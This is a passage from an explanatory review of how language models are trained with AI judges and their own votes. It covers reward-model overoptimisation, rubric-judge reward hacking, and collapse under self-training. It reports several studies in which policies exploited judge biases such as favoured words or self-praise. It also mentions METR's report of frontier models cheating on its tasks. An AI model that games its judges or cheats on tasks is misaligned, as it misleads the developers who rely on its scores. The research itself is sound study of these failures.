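A judge that scores most answers correctly can still be a poor target for training. RL trains the model to produce answers that score highly, and these include both good answers and answers that the judge overrates. Optimising more strongly for the judge's scores can therefore make the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying people to score every answer. They replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and checked the gold score along the way.

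At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In best-of-$n$, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, without any further training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and on the method. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve gives a gold score of 0.75 at $d = 1$, 1 at $d = 2$, 0.75 at $d = 3$ and 0, its starting value, at $d = 4$. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is about 2.7 times as large.

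Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall in quality. If a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so quality would never fall. The fall suggests that the judge makes other kinds of error, for example on answers unlike any it learned from.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

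Judges with rubrics have the same problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak or a strong judge. They compared the judge's decisions with those of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows their medical runs:

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
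|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Reached 0.316 at the end |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in training. The most common mistake, a third of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, the judge might give credit for a diagnosis alone when the criterion required both a diagnosis and a reason.

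A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. After training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content, which is how the answer recommending butter beat the brief one.

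In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Without this change, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from its training judge climbed to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

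Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge to see when a policy would exploit them. On an instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 when the judge favoured certain words, but only at step 478 when it favoured answers that praised themselves. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers, so training for quality also encouraged them, whereas self-praise was more common in bad answers. Exploiting the self-praise bias could still do a lot of damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise. Two of the eight runs showed no exploitation, perhaps because the favoured behaviour was too rare for the policy to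 find.

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that frontier models were cheating on its tasks, so exploitation isn't limited to models trained with AI judges.

### What human labels still supply

An AI judge can add information that a set of preference pairs lacks, because its pretraining text contains a lot about what people like. But it can't reliably predict preferences that nobody has written down or that have recently changed. Someone at Anthropic had to decide that an explanation was better than an evasive answer before any model could apply that rule. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) warns that a very short constitution leaves important questions about values to an opaque model.

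New labels are more useful than further training on old ones. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, training a reward model four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially. The gold labels came from a larger model, but they stood in for human judgements that the smaller reward model hadn't been trained on.

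People can also check the judge on a sample of comparisons, which requires far fewer human labels than having people rate them all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes research that combines many biased AI labels with a small number of human ones. Suppose a judge picks a new model over the old one in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People rate a random 500 of these and pick the new model in 52%, while the judge picks it in 61% of the same 500. The judge overrates the new model by about 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 51%, which is almost no improvement over the old model.

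The ratings need to cover the current policy's answers, because a judge's errors can grow as the policy learns to exploit them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, so that score could not be used to decide when to stop. Expectations can also change, which is why Pan and colleagues, cited in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), argue for keeping people involved.

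## Can a model improve by judging its own answers?

The AI judges described so far stay fixed while the policy trains. If the policy judges its own answers, the judge can improve along with it, and developers don't need access to a better model. But the model may then train on its own mistakes in judging.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B in this way:

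1. They ran SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer.
2. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
3. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
4. The same model gave each answer a score out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers took the average.
5. The best and worst answers became a preference pair for DPO.
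6. The resulting model went back to step 2.

The table shows the model after SFT and after each of two rounds of self-training. AlpacaEval here measures how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval wins | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
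| Maths, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other subjects, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model improved as a writer and as a judge, but not at school maths. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 may have scored them higher for that. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a rerun on Llama 3 8B that controlled for length. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9% to 35.5% over four rounds while answers grew by only 6%, so length isn't the whole explanation. The fourth round added just 0.6 points.

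Yuan and colleagues' loop did use some outside information. To make the judging examples, they had a model write judgements and kept those that matched human rankings. Training on these raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, whereas the two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. They also used Claude 2, a stronger model at the time, to decide when to stop each DPO run.

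### Voting on the answer

For questions with a short final answer, a model can learn from agreement among its own answers, without having to judge them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. It then trained the model with ordinary RL, giving a reward of 1 to answers that matched the most common one and 0 to the rest. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing their correct answers.

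| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Part of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers rather than getting better at mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math got only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072, so it was probably rambling and often running out of space. After training, those answers averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

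### Where can the improvement come from?

The data-processing inequality implies that a model can't get new information from its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it can still make better use of the information it has. A model may give a good response a high probability and yet rarely write it.

Suppose a model begins its response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it picks one of three equally likely continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 20%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a response that begins with A, even though the most likely response begins with B. In general, finding the most likely response can take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating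 the probability of a given response is easy.

Huang and colleagues call it sharpening when training moves probability towards responses that the model already rates highly. In the simplest case, the reward is the log-probability that the starting model gives to a response. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

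*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the current model supplies the reward in every round. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and its commonest wrong answer 25% of the time. The other 35% is split evenly between seven more wrong answers. Treating each answer as one response, three rounds with $\beta = 1$ give:

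| Round | Right answer | Commonest wrong answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.0% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

If the shares are reversed, so that the right answer starts at 25% and the wrong one at 40%, the same calculation gives the right answer a final share of 2.3%, and the model becomes almost certain of the wrong one. Majority voting leads to the same result. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

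The average score can still rise a lot. If 70% of the questions in a test are like the first case and 30% are like the reversed one, accuracy rises from 35.5% to 69.1%. Training has made a single answer nearly as accurate as a vote over many samples, but that vote would have scored about 70% from the start, so the model hasn't learned the answer to any new question.

Sharpening also requires the model to sample the good response. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the likeliest response. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, the model has to write about a thousand responses to produce it once. They also show that RL with deliberate exploration can sometimes need fewer samples.

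### How training can beat the vote

Zuo and colleagues' trained models did better than the original models' votes. A single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training, for example, was right more often than a vote over 64 of its answers before training. This could not have happened if voting only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately.

They attribute this partly to what they call lucky hits. On AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the voted answer, even when that answer was wrong, and so correctly scored 0.

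An update can favour a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose a model writes ten answers, of which one is right, two give the same wrong answer and seven are all different and wrong. The repeated wrong answer wins the vote, so its two copies score 1 and the other eight answers score 0. The score of 0 is correct for the seven scattered answers, so 70% of the rewards are correct. But after subtracting the mean, each copy of the repeated wrong answer gets a weight of +0.8 and the right answer gets −0.2, so the update favours the wrong answer.

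Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each update combines the gradients from many questions and changes parameters that all of them share. In their measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. With 256 questions, unrelated errors add up to only about 16 times the size of a single error ($\sqrt{256}$), while whatever the questions share adds up to 256 times its size in a single question.

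Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, using the majority vote among its own answers in place of true labels. In the first batch, the vote was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the combined update from the batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because it reinforced approaches that had worked on the other problems. For five models, they couldn't distinguish the average direction of the update under majority voting from its direction under true labels.

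They also corrupted the true labels. If each reward flips at random with probability $\epsilon$, the expected update is multiplied by $1 - 2\epsilon$ but keeps its direction, so flipping 30% of the rewards leaves an update 40% of the original size. When the same number of flips followed a rule, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the direction changed. Majority voting should therefore work when a model's mistakes are specific to each question and fail when they come from a common misconception. Training with true labels also gave better final results on new problems than training with majority votes, so the two rewards are not interchangeable over a whole run.

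### How much better do models judge than write?

A model that judges its own answers could in principle reject a mistake that many of them share. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much such judging helps in *Mind the Gap*. They had a model write 128 answers to each question, judge them all, and discard those it rated poorly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all 128.

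Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 40 right and 20 wrong, so accuracy rises from 50% among all answers to 67% among those it keeps, a gap of 17 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict it was.

The table shows results for Qwen2 models of three sizes. Natural Questions asks for facts, and the Sudoku puzzles have a four-by-four grid.

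| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions: gap | 0.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap | 0.0 points | −0.1 points | 17.0 points |

Judging a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, so models of any size are almost no better at judging facts than at answering. A Sudoku solution is easy to check in theory, but only the largest models could check one well enough to benefit from judging their own answers.

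On maths problems, the smallest models had no useful gap. For larger models, Song and colleagues measured the gap as a fraction of the room left for improvement. With some judging methods, this fraction grew steadily with pretraining compute. When they used one model to judge another's answers, a larger judge widened the gap and a larger writer narrowed it, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

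The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on the GSM8K answers the models had accepted. It fell at about the same rate for 7B and 72B models. Some of the first round's improvement came only from putting answers in the expected format. All of these are base models from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may be different sizes in current models.

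### Asking a model to check its work

One could also skip the training and ask a model to review its own answer. Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that reviewing didn't improve reasoning without outside help. They pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

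Reviewing its own answers can raise or lower a model's score, depending on when the review stops. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and its review would correct ten wrong answers but spoil 15 right ones. If it reviews all 100 answers, its score falls to 55. If someone with the answer key stops it from reviewing the right answers, its score rises to 70, although it is no better at finding mistakes. Kumar and colleagues saw the same kind of drop after self-review in Gemini 1.5 Flash before they trained it to correct itself.

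Newer reasoning models check their work without being asked, and they often find mistakes before giving an answer. But models such as DeepSeek R1 learned to do this through RL with verifiable rewards, and smaller models often learned it by training on their outputs, so outside information about which answers were right had already shaped how they check. Their answers still vary enough for voting to help. TTRL, which trains a model on the majority vote among its own answers, raised an 8B Llama model trained on R1's answers from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

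### When self-training goes on too long

A model can make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes models that were rewarded for matching the majority vote among their own answers. They improved at first, but later the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on held-out problems collapsed, because the models had learned to give consistent answers regardless of the question.

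*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions. By step 846, the model answered "0" both to a question about a sugar solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel. On the sugar question, it worked out the right answer, 68.4 grams, and then wrote 0. It received the full reward because all of its attempts agreed.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) shows an earlier stage of the problem. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024, its attempts came to agree with one another much faster under voted labels than under true ones. Agreement soon reached its maximum, and accuracy stopped improving around step 125, as expected once all the rewards are equal.

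*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards of this kind, including votes and measures of the model's confidence. Scores rose and then fell with all of them. Adjusting the method didn't prevent the collapse, and its timing depended on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy. Small datasets were safer, even when the model's first choice was wrong on every question. This is surprising because Wilson and colleagues' account suggests that errors build up when training repeats the same questions. Perhaps a model can memorise a few voted answers without changing much else.

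Self-training reduces the variety of a model's answers before it reduces their accuracy. In Song and colleagues' experiments, each round made the model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many. They suggest that the model wrongly rejects rare correct answers. In the example with the shares reversed, 64 attempts would almost certainly include the right answer at the start, but would miss it more than a fifth of the time after three rounds.

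More careful voting can fix only some of this. In the original example, where the right answer has a 40% share, a vote over 64 samples picks a wrong answer by chance about 7% of the time, and more samples would reduce that. With the shares reversed, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of error and conclude that a model generally can't detect the second kind without outside supervision. Their method therefore targets the first kind by making more cautious updates when a vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the best existing voting method in 24 of 30 tests.

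The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other safeguards, including asking the same question in different words and intervening when a correct answer starts to disappear from the votes. These make a wrong majority answer less likely to become established, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

### Letting outside information in

Even a simple outside check makes a difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5B reasoning model on its own short answers, with a program removing the wrong ones, the share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.6%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool-based check of the answers to the vote. If an answer that passed the check counted double, 25 right answers that passed would outvote 40 wrong ones that didn't.

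Self-distillation with feedback uses outside information that is more detailed than a right-or-wrong signal. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes one version. The model, acting as the student, writes an answer, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message. A second copy of the model then reads the question, the feedback and the answer, and assigns a probability to each token in the answer. The student trains on these probabilities as in on-policy distillation. It never sees the feedback, so it has to learn to write what it would have written if it had.

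Suppose a program crashes because a loop runs one step too far. The student wrote `<=`, after giving it a probability of 0.7 and `<` a probability of 0.3. The copy that has read the error message gives `<=` only 0.1 and `<` 0.9, so the score for the student's token is ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.9. Most other tokens get similar probabilities from both copies, so their scores are close to zero. A failed test alone wouldn't have singled out that token. Error messages also show what to change when all the student's attempts fail.

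Hübotter and colleagues' method learned from fewer attempts and reached higher accuracy than RL with right-or-wrong scores in tests on science questions, tool use and programming. When the environment returned only a score, they could still use the method by showing one of the student's successful attempts at the same problem to the teacher copy.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher copy a demonstration instead of an error message. The student answers without seeing the demonstration, and the teacher grades each token. Because the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, the two usually write similarly. Students trained this way learned new skills and facts better than models trained with SFT, and forgot less of what they could already do. This fits the earlier finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when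 training keeps them close to where they started.

In both methods, the teacher is better than the student only if the model can use the information it is given. A small model that can't interpret an error message will grade its program much as it did without the message. The teacher also has information that the student lacks, as in the game with two boxes. If the teacher is given the final answer, it may assign a high probability to a student's lucky guess, and the student could then learn to state answers more confidently than its own information justifies.
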